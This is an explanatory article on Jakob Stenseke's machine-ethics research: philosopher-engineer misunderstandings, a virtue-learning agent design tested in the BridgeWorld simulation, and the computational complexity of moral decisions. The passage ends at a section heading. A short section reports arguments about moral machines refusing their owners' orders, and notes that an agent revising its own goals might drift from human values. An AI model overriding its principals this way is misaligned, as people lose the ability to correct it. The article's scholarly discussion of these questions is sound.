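# Jakob Stenseke on artificial virtuous agents and the computational complexity of ethics

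## Machine ethics and the misunderstandings between philosophers and engineers

Jakob Stenseke is a philosopher who studies whether people can build machines that reason and act morally, and what the attempt shows about morality. Stenseke is now a postdoctoral fellow in the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, according to Lund University's *Jakob Stenseke* staff page, remains an affiliated researcher in practical philosophy at Lund, in Sweden. The doctoral project behind most of the work began at Lund in 2020, funded by the Wallenberg foundations' programme on AI, the humanities and society. Stenseke defended the resulting dissertation, *How to build nice robots* (2025), in April 2025. It consists of an introduction of about a hundred pages and seven papers. One paper (2022) deals with the misunderstandings between philosophers and engineers. Two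 papers on "artificial virtuous agents" (2023 and 2024) present a design for machines that learn virtues and a simulation that tests it. "The use and abuse of normative ethics for moral machines" (2023) criticises building machines from moral theories, and "On the computational complexity of ethics" (2024) examines how much computation moral decisions take. The other two, on moral agency, are an essay on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2022) and a manuscript, unpublished when the dissertation went to press, with a theory that combines an agent's inner capacities with its place in human practices.

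### The field and its vocabulary

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how machines can have the capacity for moral reasoning and action. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, introduced it as a research programme at the turn of the century, as Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) recall in *Towards Moral Machines*. Researchers in neighbouring fields such as AI safety and algorithmic fairness want machines that do no harm and treat people equally. Machine ethicists also want the machine itself to make decisions based on some conception of right and wrong, and they call such a machine an artificial moral agent.

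Many in machine ethics use a classification that the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006 to distinguish how much morality a machine involves. As Stenseke summarises it, an ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has an ethical effect, intended or not, such as a lever that someone trips over. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a fail-safe. An explicit ethical agent can itself process ethically relevant information and act on it. A full ethical agent also has the other features of human morality, such as consciousness and free will, and the standard example is an adult human. Impact agents and implicit agents are already common. Most technical work in machine ethics concerns explicit agents, and whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent is disputed.

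An explicit agent needs a built-in account of what makes acts right or wrong, which engineers usually take from a normative theory. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being among the people it affects. Deontologists judge an act by whether it conforms to a duty or rule, such as the rule against killing. Virtue ethicists begin with character, meaning dispositions like courage and fairness that a person acquires through practice, and with the practical wisdom that comes from experience.

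### Whether to build moral machines at all

The public seems averse to machines making morally relevant decisions. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found this aversion in 2018 for decisions in medicine, law and the military, even when the decisions turned out well. Machine ethicists have offered several reasons for developing such machines anyway. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined those reasons in 2019 and concluded that none of them holds up. Stenseke discusses five of these reasons.

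The most common reason given for building moral machines is that they are inevitable. On this argument, machines are taking over work as drivers, teachers and carers, and any ordinary decision in such work can become a moral one, so the machines will need moral capacities. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept the premise about work but deny that machines therefore need moral capacities. A heart monitor, for example, operates in a setting full of moral decisions, but it only passes information to the doctors who make them. They respond similarly to the claim that moral machines would harm people less than amoral ones, arguing that engineers could reduce harm just as much by making machines safe.

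Another argument for moral machines is that they would resist misuse. A moral robot would refuse to help a burglar into a house, while an amoral one might comply. But a machine that can refuse a burglar can also refuse its owner, and Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that people then lose the power to override it when they think it is mistaken. Stenseke illustrates the problem with a car whose breathalyser stops someone from driving away from violence.

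Some machine ethicists hope to build machines that are morally better than people. Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots programmed with the laws of war would not murder or rape the civilians of a conquered village. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that calling a machine morally superior assumes that a standard of morality exists and that we know it, and many people doubt both. Stenseke adds that if a machine presented a moral truth no human could have discovered, people would have to accept it on blind trust. Shannon Vallor worries that people who hand their moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making those decisions themselves.

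The last reason is that building a moral machine teaches the builder about morality. To program even the principle "do no harm", someone has to spell out what harm is and which acts and states of affairs amount to it, which a human reader of the principle usually doesn't do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that people do not reason from ethical theories, so a machine that did would reveal little about them.

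Stenseke finds merit in all five reasons and accepts much of the criticism, but gives two replies in defence of carrying on. One is that the objection about understanding seems to concern machines that engineers derive from ethical theory alone. Stenseke leaves open whether it also counts against projects that try to take account of the other things human morality depends on, such as cognition and limited resources. Taking account of at least some of these is a primary aim of the dissertation.

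The other reply is that nobody can properly judge whether moral machines are desirable before knowing which ones are possible. Stenseke makes a strong claim, that developing the machines is necessary for assessing them, and a weaker one, that the assessment needs concrete ideas about what can be built. Only the weaker claim is plausible, because a detailed design or a simulation can supply those ideas without committing anyone to a finished product. The reply also works better against some objections than others. Whether a safe machine would prevent as much harm as a moral one depends on what engineers can make. The loss of human control does not depend on it in the same way, because any machine that declines orders on moral grounds takes a decision away from somebody, however well it works. Stenseke accordingly limits the claim, accepting that some inventions are so dangerous that the idea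 alone is reason enough to oppose them, and that every project must be justified at every stage.

### Two approaches to the same machine

Stenseke wrote about this tension between building and criticising at the start of the doctoral work, in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines* (2022). The paper divides machine ethics into a philosophical and an engineering approach. Researchers taking the first ask what computer systems ought to do and which systems anyone ought to build. Those taking the second ask what kind of morality a computer can implement and which moral systems are feasible. Plenty of work mixes the two. But philosophers need not consider what is technically possible, and engineers need not consider ethical arguments, so some philosophers speculate about the moral consequences of machines that nobody can build, while some computer scientists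 reduce a moral domain to an optimisation problem and declare it solved.

The disciplines also differ in what they count as finished research. In computer science it is typically an artefact, with experiments that show what it can do. A critical philosopher aims at a normative conclusion, which may well be that the artefact should not exist. To build a working system, an engineer must simplify the moral phenomenon until a computer can handle it, and Stenseke suspects that this influences the choice of theory. Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 50 implementations in 2020 and found that 28 used deontology, consequentialism or a combination of both. Stenseke's explanation is that duties translate easily into conditional statements ("if X, do Y") and that utility resembles the reward which a learning algorithm maximises. This is plausible, but the count doesn't show that it is correct,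 because engineers might have picked these theories simply because they are two of the most prominent in moral philosophy.

Philosophers of science call it disciplinary capture when the standards and methods of one discipline take over a joint project, and Stenseke describes how this can happen from either side. If engineers dominate, the ethicist may end up writing a few pages on the possible consequences of a machine whose existence nobody has justified, which amounts to "ethics washing". If philosophers dominate, the engineers may face concepts that nobody can program, or what Stenseke calls moral gatekeeping, the argument that a machine cannot be moral because it lacks some feature X, which cannot be computed. John-Stewart Gordon's account of the mistakes that robotics researchers make for lack of ethical training is a milder example of the philosophers' side. According to a summary on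 The Ethics Blog (2020), these researchers may mistake a few well-known principles of bioethics for the whole of ethics, or suppose that a computer could find moral principles by analysing cases.

Part of the conflict comes from words that the two disciplines use differently, most clearly "autonomy". In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, an agent is autonomous when it acts under a law it gives itself, and many philosophers treat this, or the related ability to have done otherwise, as a condition of moral responsibility. In AI development, the word usually means that a system can perform a task without human supervision. Stenseke gives the example of a self-driving car, which is autonomous in the engineer's sense because it gets from A to B without a driver, but not in the Kantian sense, because it does not set its own goal, adopt its own rules or have the choice to refuse.

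The difference matters when each side draws conclusions. An engineer may reason that the car is autonomous and no human will be there to decide in an emergency, so its software needs some ethics. A Kantian may reason that moral agents must be autonomous and the car is not, so it cannot be a moral agent or deserve blame. Both conclusions can be true, though they sound opposed, because the engineer's is about who controls the car at a given moment and the Kantian's is about who can answer for what it does. If they used separate words for the two kinds of autonomy, they could discuss whether anyone should leave such a decision to a machine that cannot answer for it, on which they may really disagree.

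"Rationality" is even more ambiguous, since it can mean maximising one's own interest, pursuing a goal, responding to reasons or obeying the Kantian moral law. Better definitions would not, however, end the dispute over consciousness. Some philosophers hold that nothing can be a moral agent without conscious experience, while their opponents reject this requirement as impractical because nobody can verify consciousness from the outside. Stenseke also traces some disagreement to motivated reasoning. A researcher who sets out to build an ethical machine has to assume that it is possible, and may adopt the view that the mind is a kind of computation because the project depends on it, regardless of its merits.

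### Two remedies and how a team might use them

Stenseke's first proposal is that technical possibility and moral desirability should constrain each other from the beginning. The morality a machine ought to have should depend on what it could feasibly have, and being able to build a machine should not settle whether to build it. Johanna Seibt and colleagues made a similar demand in social robotics in 2018, complaining that engineers first find out what robots can do and ethicists deliberate only afterwards about what the robots should do.

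The other proposal is the "metacognitive scaffold", which Stenseke takes from the philosophers of science Sophie van Baalen and Mieke Boon. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and the scaffold is a list of questions that researchers answer in writing about how their discipline produces knowledge and what it assumes. Experts rarely notice these methods and assumptions in their own work. Stenseke's version for machine ethics has ten topics: consciousness, autonomy, rationality, normative ethics, metaethics (the nature of moral judgements and how to evaluate them), implementation, technology, research aim, justification and technological assessment. Each topic has one or more questions and a list of possible answers. Under implementation, for example, researchers say whether the machine should get its ethics "top-down" from principles, "bottom-up" through learning, or by a mixture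 of the two.

Stenseke does not work through a project, but suppose that a philosopher and an engineer are designing a robot that brings medicine to nursing home residents at night. They answer the questions separately and then compare their answers. On five of the topics, they find the following.

| Topic | The philosopher's answer | The engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Residents decide about their own treatment | The robot works without staff present |
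| Normative ethics | A resident's refusal outweighs the benefit of the medicine | The best policy is the one with the fewest missed doses |
| Research aim | To find out whether a machine should do this job | To produce a prototype and test it |
| Justification | None so far, since a nurse could do the work | The home has too few night staff, and missed doses cause harm |
| Technological assessment | The robot will recognise an informed refusal | Nobody has yet tested whether it can tell refusal from confusion |

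The comparison shows the philosopher and the engineer that they have been using "autonomy" for both the resident's right to refuse and the robot's unsupervised operation, and that more of one could mean less of the other. It also shows that the philosopher's rule about refusals depends on an ability that the engineer cannot confirm the robot has. Each discipline therefore constrains the other. Until tests show that the robot has the ability, the rule gives it no usable guidance, and an engineer who simply minimised missed doses would build a machine that pesters people who have said no. The team might settle on a robot that records the refusal and calls a nurse. They might also conclude that the home needs another nurse, and the scaffold is useful only if it leaves them free to reach that conclusion.

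Answers about technological assessment go out of date faster than those on any other topic, and Stenseke's own have changed. In the Swedish opinion piece *Välkommen till singulariteten!*, Stenseke (2026) calls it a naive illusion to keep saying that AI can do one thing but never another, and expects AI soon to surpass most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, if it has not already. Stenseke adds that human checking would still matter a great deal in ethics, because moral theories have to stand up to human practice and preference. In *Kunskap är mänskligt!*, Andreas Tranvik (2026) objected that this was undisguised technological determinism. Stenseke (2026) replied in *Kunskapen kan förbli mänsklig, även i singulariteten* that the speculations were obviously speculations, and that the prediction rested on a series of milestones in AI. The exchange resembles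 the disputes in the 2022 paper, whose tenth topic is meant to separate forecasts from claims about present technology. It also shows a weakness in using feasibility as a constraint, since a machine that nobody can build when a philosopher writes about it may become feasible a few years later.

Conceptual analysis of this kind can show that two apparently opposed claims are compatible, as with the autonomous car, or that an argument depends on an undefended premise. It cannot show how much of the disagreement in machine ethics comes from confusion. Stenseke gives examples from published work and cites Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, who in 2020 judged the debate on artificial moral agency "conceptually confused and practically inert", but this evidence doesn't establish how common the problem is. Stenseke grants that some of the conflicts cannot be resolved and that a field can benefit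 from them.

Whether the remedies work is an empirical question, and Stenseke reports no trial in which a team filled in the ten topics or was compared with a team that did not. Philosophers and engineers do collaborate. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), for example, combines a philosophical theory of reasons with a learning agent, and adds components meant to guarantee that the agent complies with the obligations it infers, but it does not test the scaffold. Stenseke's own project began with the engineer's conviction that the best way to learn about something is to try to build it, and there was a robot lab ten metres from the office. Four years later, Stenseke had still not made it to the lab, having found that a builder first needs a blueprint, and that the search for one led back to the philosophical debates the project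 was supposed to escape.

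## A design for virtuous machines and its test in simulation

Stenseke settled on a design for a machine that learns virtues from experience. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) sets out the design, and a year later Stenseke tested a small version of it in a simulated world. The dissertation lists the two papers under 2023 and 2024 because the journal *AI & Society* published them online well before printing them.

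### Why builders liked virtue ethics and avoided it

Researchers had recommended virtue ethics for machines since at least 1995, and Stenseke describes four attractions. Virtue ethicists judge a person's whole character, including the emotions and habits behind an act, so their theory covers more of moral life than a list of duties or a sum of outcomes. Their emphasis on learning suits a machine that will meet situations its programmers did not foresee. This emphasis also fits connectionism, the theory that networks of simple units resembling neurons can explain how minds work, and the artificial neural networks that now dominate AI. Virtue ethicists also tie moral ability to ability in general. Someone who cannot swim cannot courageously save a person from drowning, and a self-driving car with faulty brakes cannot avoid some collisions whatever its software does. A machine's virtues would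 therefore depend on its job, and a companion robot in elderly care would need different ones from a car.

None of the implementations that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had virtue ethics as its main focus. Courage is harder to define than a rule or a quantity to maximise, because the word both describes an act and praises it, and people learn to apply it through long experience of other people's motives. The instruction to "do what a virtuous person would do" also does not specify the steps to program.

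Some critics conclude that machines cannot have virtues because machines follow rules and virtuous people do not. Stenseke replies that a single neuron also follows a simple rule, firing or not firing, while the brain's 86 billion neurons together support thought that doesn't follow rules in this sense. A large artificial network could differ from its units in the same way. This reply rebuts an argument that machine virtue is impossible, but it doesn't show that any network has acquired a virtue.

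Three other difficulties influenced the design. Human virtue seems to depend on rationality, autonomy and consciousness, which nobody knows how to build, and a conscious machine might suffer. Philosophers have never agreed on a list of virtues. Earlier proposals for artificial virtue either left out the technical details or could not work in practice. For example, Don Howard and Ioan Muntean suggested evolving populations of neural networks until virtuous ones appeared. Stenseke considers this infeasible because the search would have infinitely many dimensions.

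Some machine ethicists avoid the need for a list by having the machine imitate good people. Stenseke objects that someone must first decide who is good. In the dissertation, he illustrates another risk with a fictional robot called AristoMatic, which tries to learn courage by copying a group of thrill-seekers and mistakes their bravado for courage.

### From perception to disposition

Stenseke avoids these difficulties by adopting moral functionalism, the view that anything that functions as a virtue is one, whatever it is made of. On this view, a machine has something like courage if it has a stable but trainable disposition to respond to dangerous situations with suitable actions, even if it does not feel brave.

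The simplest such disposition is a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It multiplies an input x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 ("save") if w × x + b is greater than 0, and 0 ("don't save") otherwise. Training raises or lowers the weight, much as a person can become bolder or more timid. A virtue that involves choosing among many actions needs a larger network.

Stenseke adapts Aristotle's idea of eudaimonia, or flourishing, to measure whether the machine's dispositions are improving. The designer chooses what the agent should strive for, called its e-type, such as giving food to others, or gaining praise and avoiding blame. The agent keeps a running measure, called its e-value, of how much it has attained this goal. Changes in the e-value are the eudaimonic reward, which the agent uses to develop virtues that serve the designer's chosen values. An agent could in principle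 also revise its own e-type, as people do when they realise that fame will not make them happy, but Stenseke advises caution because its values might then depart from human ones.

The remaining part is phronesis, Aristotle's term for the practical wisdom that an experienced adult has and a well-meaning child lacks. Stenseke reduces it to learning from experience, mainly through reinforcement learning. In this method a program tries actions, receives a number as a reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The adjusted behaviour is a policy, which determines what the agent does in each state it may find itself in. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

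Φ₀ + γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + …

where Φ₀ is the first eudaimonic reward, Φ₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the first matters, and close to 1 a distant reward counts for almost as much as an immediate one. Any reinforcement learner could have this formula. What makes the design virtue-ethical is the division of the policy into separate dispositions and the interpretation of the reward.

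Suppose an agent with the praise-and-blame reward comes across another agent in danger. An input network, which developers have trained on labelled examples, classifies the situation as one that calls for courage and passes it to the courage network. The courage network assesses the risk and selects an action, which depends on where its weights lie between cowardice and recklessness. In this case, the agent attempts a rescue. An outcome network then classifies the other agents' reaction as praise or blame. Praise raises the e-value, so the learning system strengthens the courage network's tendency to respond this way in similar situations, while blame weakens that tendency. If the result is exceptionally bad, the learning system can also correct the input network, since the situation may have called for a different virtue.

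An agent can also learn from a moral exemplar, another agent with the same e-type and a higher e-value, by directly copying its behaviour or its virtues. This settles who counts as good, but only relative to the e-type. Because a high e-value may be due to luck, Stenseke suggests requiring the exemplar's e-value to be higher by more than luck could explain.

Because the agent learns its virtues from outcomes, a critic may call the design consequentialism with an extra layer. Stenseke answers that outcomes guide the learning, while the agent's character produces the action. The design does differ from consequentialism at the moment of choice, because the agent doesn't compare consequences. But some consequentialists also recommend acting from settled rules or habits that tend to have good results. William Bauer argued in 2020 that a utilitarian machine of this kind would have the advantages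 of a virtuous one and could start with widely accepted rules, such as human rights. Stenseke replies that dispositions are meant for situations where no simple rule applies, and that designers can put accepted values into the reward. An experiment could test whether learned dispositions do better than rules in such situations.

### Life and death in BridgeWorld

The second paper, *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022), reported the experiment and presented what was, to Stenseke's knowledge, the first computational implementation devoted solely to virtue ethics. In a tragedy of the commons, individuals pursue their own interests and leave everyone worse off. Stenseke created one in BridgeWorld, a simulated group of five islands. The agents live on the central island and cross bridges to reach the other four, only one of which has food at any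 time. The food moves every four days. Each agent starts with five units of energy and uses one a day, and a trip to the island with food brings in 1.25. On every trip out, an agent has a one in ten chance of falling into the water.

Three numbers between −1 and +1 make up an agent's character, and each governs one dilemma:

- **Honesty.** An agent that does not know where the food is can ask another. The other tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and it knows the answer, and lies if its honesty is below 0.
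- **Courage.** An agent that has fallen in calls to those who crossed the same bridge that day. The simulation draws a random strength for the current, between −1 and +1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds this number. The chance of success falls from certainty at −1 to nothing at +1, and a failed attempt drowns both agents.
- **Generosity.** A hungry agent can beg another for food. The other gives up 1.25 units if its generosity is above 0.

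An agent never gains directly by helping another, but it may need help itself later. After each choice, the learning system moves the relevant number by 0.1 in the direction the reward favours. When an agent dies, a new one replaces it. The new agent usually inherits the average of two randomly chosen agents' virtues, but one time in twenty it gets random ones. The population therefore evolves even when no agent learns.

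Stenseke compared three kinds of reward. The selfish reward favours refusing to share food and ignoring calls for help. The praise-and-blame reward favours what other agents praise, which is telling the truth, rescuing and sharing. The third, which Stenseke calls selfish/selfless, is a hybrid. Stenseke tested each reward with and without letting agents copy exemplars, and added a seventh condition with no learning. Each condition was run ten times, and each run had 100 agents with the same kind of reward and lasted 1,000 days.

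| Condition | Mean death rate (standard deviation) | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 (0.913) | 20.4 |
| Selfish | 3.037 (0.257) | 15.2 |
| No learning | 2.452 (0.508) | 12.3 |
| Praise and blame, with exemplars | 2.286 (0.075) | 11.4 |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 (0.042) | 11.1 |
| Selfish/selfless | 1.843 (0.033) | 9.2 |
| Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 1.803 (0.026) | 9.0 |

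Stenseke divides deaths per day by five to make the graphs easier to compare, so the last column multiplies the death rate by five. The published averages must also have been divided by five, because about ten of the 100 agents fall in each day, and a selfish population that rescues nobody could not lose only three.

The hybrid reward reduced deaths by about a quarter compared with no learning, and its results varied little between runs. Praise and blame reduced deaths only slightly, by less than half the standard deviation of the runs without learning. This surprised Stenseke, who attributes it partly to the recklessness and self-sacrifice that praise encourages. Without learning, the most self-sacrificing agents tend to die before they can pass on their virtues. In one such run, average courage fell to −0.45 and average generosity to −0.28 by the end.

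The rules of the rescue explain why recklessness causes so many deaths. If nobody helps, one agent dies. Nobody dies in a successful rescue and two agents die in a failed one, so an attempt is worth making only when it is more likely to succeed than fail, which is when the current is below 0. If all strengths of current are equally likely, about 7.5 agents will drown each day when they all have a courage of exactly 0. Ten will drown whether agents always attempt a rescue or never do. The hybrid's total of about nine deaths a day, including starvation, is therefore close to the best the rules allow.

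Exemplars helped slightly under the hybrid reward and made the selfish population much worse. Stenseke doesn't explain the second result. Perhaps the selfish reward neither encourages nor discourages honesty, so copying could by chance spread one successful agent's lying through the whole population. That would fit the large variation between the selfish runs with exemplars.

### How much depends on the designer

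These results show that simple agents can learn dispositions that keep more of them alive, and that the choice of reward matters a great deal. They are weaker evidence for the whole design. BridgeWorld agents have no input network to work out which virtue a situation calls for, because the simulation sends each kind of request to the matching virtue. For the same reason, the virtues never conflict, as honesty and compassion do when the truth would hurt. Each virtue is a single number with a threshold, which amounts to a conditional rule such as "if courage exceeds the current, attempt a rescue". Stenseke rejects the charge that the model is therefore really deontological, and points out that large networks can behave in ways that no simple rule describes. But the agents in the experiment don't have large networks, so the experiment cannot settle the dispute with Bauer. Larger networks would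 also be harder to understand. Three numbers describe a BridgeWorld agent's character, but the workings of a large network may be as opaque as a brain's, and people expect a moral agent to be able to explain itself.

Stenseke also decided what would count as success. Aristotle held that courage is a mean between two extremes, and the mean is best in BridgeWorld because Stenseke set the rules so that two agents die when a rescue fails. Honesty has no such mean, and Stenseke grants that it may simply be good in BridgeWorld. Stenseke measures success by the death rate, a utilitarian measure that no agent inside the world can observe, and acknowledges that it leaves out equality, respect and justice.

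Stenseke defines two of the three kinds of reward, the selfish one and praise and blame, but doesn't specify what the winning selfish/selfless reward favours. This is the most serious gap, because a reader cannot tell whether the agents found a balance between self-interest and altruism themselves or were given one. Stenseke also writes that hungrier and more selfish agents beg more, but the printed formula multiplies hunger by (generosity + 1)/2, which makes more generous agents beg more. This may be only a misprint. The software, which Stenseke offers on request, could settle both questions.

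In the dissertation, Stenseke recalls learning from the simulation that seemingly minor technical choices, such as the learning rate and the timing of updates, can decide whether a system works well or fails entirely. BridgeWorld's food supply also has a narrow margin. On the day after the food moves, agents have to guess where it is, and a quarter of them find it. Even if everyone knew the place for the next three days, the average agent would collect 4.06 units in four days and eat 4. If a trip brought in 1.2 units instead of 1.25, the average agent would collect only 3.9, and even a fully honest population would soon run short without the energy that new agents start with. Stenseke tuned the food value and the risk of falling so that starvation and drowning would be about equally common, and reports results for that one setting.

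Because all the agents in a run had the same reward, the experiment also didn't test whether virtuous agents can survive among selfish ones. Stenseke expects freeloaders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) examines such mixtures in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. The agents could choose their partners, and some types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation. This suggests that how well moral agents do depends partly on whether they can avoid selfish partners, which BridgeWorld's agents cannot, though it does not confirm Stenseke's design. An earlier paper, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), supports Stenseke's general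 approach. It argues that constraints based on any single type of morality are extremely hard to define and potentially risky, and that learning from the bottom up may be more appropriate.

### Whether a functional virtue is a virtue

Many virtue ethicists would deny that anything in BridgeWorld is courageous. For Aristotle, a virtuous person acts from good motives and understands what makes the act good, and an agent that merely acts on a threshold does neither. Stenseke's selfish agents illustrate the problem. If a virtue is any trait that raises the e-value, then ignoring a drowning neighbour is a virtue for an agent with the selfish reward. Stenseke concedes that these agents become virtuous only in the sense that they learn to be as selfish as possible, and calls their conception of eudaimonia inappropriate. But that judgement comes from the designer, not from the functional definition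 of virtue.

In the dissertation, Stenseke acknowledges that a computational account of such deeply human qualities may seem provocative, but replies that this objection misses the point. The framework is an adaptable blueprint for machines in morally significant roles, where such roles are desirable at all, rather than a recipe for artificial humans. This is a good answer if the aim is a useful care robot, because its patients need it to behave well and may not mind whether it has motives. It is less convincing for the most ambitious hope in the 2021 paper, that artificial virtuous agents might one day belong to the moral community and even become exemplars for people. Stenseke cites an experiment by Patrick Gamez and colleagues in which people were willing to attribute a moral character to AI systems, though less strongly than to humans. The experiment shows how people may treat such machines,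 but this is enough to make them members of the moral community only if moral status depends on behaviour or relationships.

The philosopher Jakob Ohlhorst thinks the research programme's idea of virtue is too narrow, because work on artificial virtues has dealt almost exclusively with moral virtues of an Aristotelian kind. In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst defines virtues broadly as excellent dispositions, which can also be epistemic (such as intellectual humility), aesthetic (such as creativity) or practical (such as the sharpness of a knife). Ohlhorst thinks the neglect of epistemic virtues is especially serious, because people use most AI systems to find things out or make things, and because moral virtue depends on epistemic virtue. In BridgeWorld, for example, an honest agent that does not know where the food is cannot help anyone find it.

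Ohlhorst also distinguishes responsibilist virtues, which require good motivation, from reliabilist virtues, which only have to produce good results reliably. Ohlhorst counts Stenseke among those who pursue the responsibilist kind, because his design includes phronesis, and doubts that many existing AI systems have the resources for it. One option is to limit artificial virtues to the reliabilist kind until there are machines that we can seriously call agents. Another is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that a system with even a limited ability to weigh reasons before deciding could have some responsibilist virtue.

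BridgeWorld's agents don't weigh reasons, so only the reliabilist description fits them. Stenseke could accept that description without giving up much, since the reply about artificial humans already drops the claim that the machines have human motives. To fit the other description, a machine would need to be something like the reason-based learning agent of 2025 described earlier. But that agent does not rely on learning alone to meet its obligations, whereas Stenseke's design leaves good conduct to learned character.

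The reliabilist description also has a drawback, because reliability holds only under certain conditions. Ohlhorst gives the example of IBM's Watson, a system for diagnosing cancer, which may give arbitrary answers when the data differ from its training data. Learned courage has the same limitation. A courage of 0 is right where a failed rescue always drowns two people, but it is too timid on a river where the rescuer usually survives.

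## How hard moral decisions are to compute

An agent in BridgeWorld decides whether to attempt a rescue by comparing two numbers, which takes a computer almost no time. Outside the simulation, a moral machine might have to predict consequences, combine several actions and allow for what other people will do. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) surveys what computer scientists have proved about the difficulty of planning, prediction, games, logic and learning, and applies the results to machines that follow consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics.

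Reynolds (2005) had already compared hedonism, consequentialism and deontology in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, and found that hedonism takes the least computation and that the other two belong to equivalent classes of difficulty.

### What makes a problem hard

Complexity theorists measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. They count steps instead of seconds because a faster computer takes less time to carry out the same steps. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A problem is tractable if such an algorithm can solve it. If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps, increasing n by one doubles the number of steps.

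The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku, for example, is quick to check even if it was slow to solve. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem is tractable. Stenseke assumes that they are different, though nobody had proved it as of December 2026.

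Some problems appear to be harder still. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that determining whether any given program will eventually stop is undecidable.

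To apply these concepts to ethics, Stenseke uses vision researcher David Marr's three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical mechanism. For a pocket calculator, these are adding two numbers, carrying digits from one column to the next, and the circuits.

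Stenseke treats a normative theory as part of the problem to be solved, not as the procedure for solving it. A procedure for being moral in general would be too vague for anyone to count its steps. A procedure for solving a particular dilemma would be more definite, but the description of a dilemma usually favours one theory already. For example, a consequentialist cannot use a list of obligations that leaves out the outcomes. With the theory included, "find the action with the best outcome" is one problem and "find an action that violates no obligation" is another, and the algorithm for each is left open. A proof that such a problem is intractable therefore applies to every algorithm for it. It also limits any more general attempt to follow the theory, because a machine that cannot apply the theory to one well-defined case cannot apply it to all cases.

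This approach requires problems with exact inputs and outputs, which real dilemmas rarely have. Stenseke justifies simplifying them by arguing that a real problem contains at least as much information as the simplified version, so the simplified version gives a reasonable lower bound on its difficulty. But additional information can make a problem easier. For example, a nurse who knows that a resident always refuses sedatives can rule out every plan that includes one.

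### Counting plans

Suppose a robot in a nursing home finds a resident awake and distressed at night. It can ask what is wrong, give a sedative, call a nurse or phone the family. Stenseke begins by giving such a machine an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly provides the moral value of any action or plan. The machine then doesn't need to predict outcomes, so the only remaining difficulty is choosing what to do.

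The robot finds the best single action by checking each one with the oracle and remembering the best so far. For n actions, this takes n checks, or 3 + 5n elementary steps by Stenseke's count. If the robot has to check several values separately, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the number of checks is n times the number of values, which is still tractable.

The robot may also do more than one thing, and the value of a combination can differ from the sum of its parts. A sedative and a conversation might each help, but a sedated resident may be too drowsy to talk. The robot therefore has to check every set of actions. Each of the n actions is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, or 15 for four actions. The order can matter too, since asking the resident before giving the sedative is better than asking afterwards. Four actions make 4 plans with one step, 12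 with two, 24 with three and 24 with four, or 64 in total.

| Possible actions | Checks for the best single action | Checks for the best set | Checks for the best ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

At one check per second, finding the best set from thirty actions would take 34 years. A machine that made a billion checks per second would need about a second for thirty actions, 13 days for fifty and 37 years for sixty. (The paper gives 37 billion years for sixty, which is the figure for one check per second.) Limiting the robot to at most two actions greatly reduces the work, because it then has only n(n + 1)/2 sets to check for n possible actions, which is 10 for four actions and 465 for thirty.

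These numbers depend on the assumption that a combination of actions can have any value, so the robot cannot infer the value of the fifteenth set from the other 14. If the values of individual actions add up, the problem is easy, because the robot can check each action alone and perform all those with a positive value, which takes n checks.

Counting checks is also different from proving that a problem is NP-hard. The count shows that a robot that skips even one set cannot be sure it has found the best one, and this would be true even if P equaled NP. A proof of NP-hardness concerns problems that someone can write down compactly, without an oracle. It shows that a fast algorithm for the problem would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Stenseke bases the claim of NP-hardness on the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact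 target. This works if the value of a plan depends on how close it comes to such a target, but not if the aim is to make a sum as large as possible.

However, even simple interactions between actions can make the problem NP-hard. Suppose that every action is worth 1 and that certain pairs of actions clash, so that performing both subtracts 2 from the total. The best total is then the size of the largest set of actions in which no two clash, and finding such a set is a well-known NP-hard problem. Moral decisions can therefore be hard in the worst case without wildly unpredictable values, but only if some actions interact.

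### Predicting consequences

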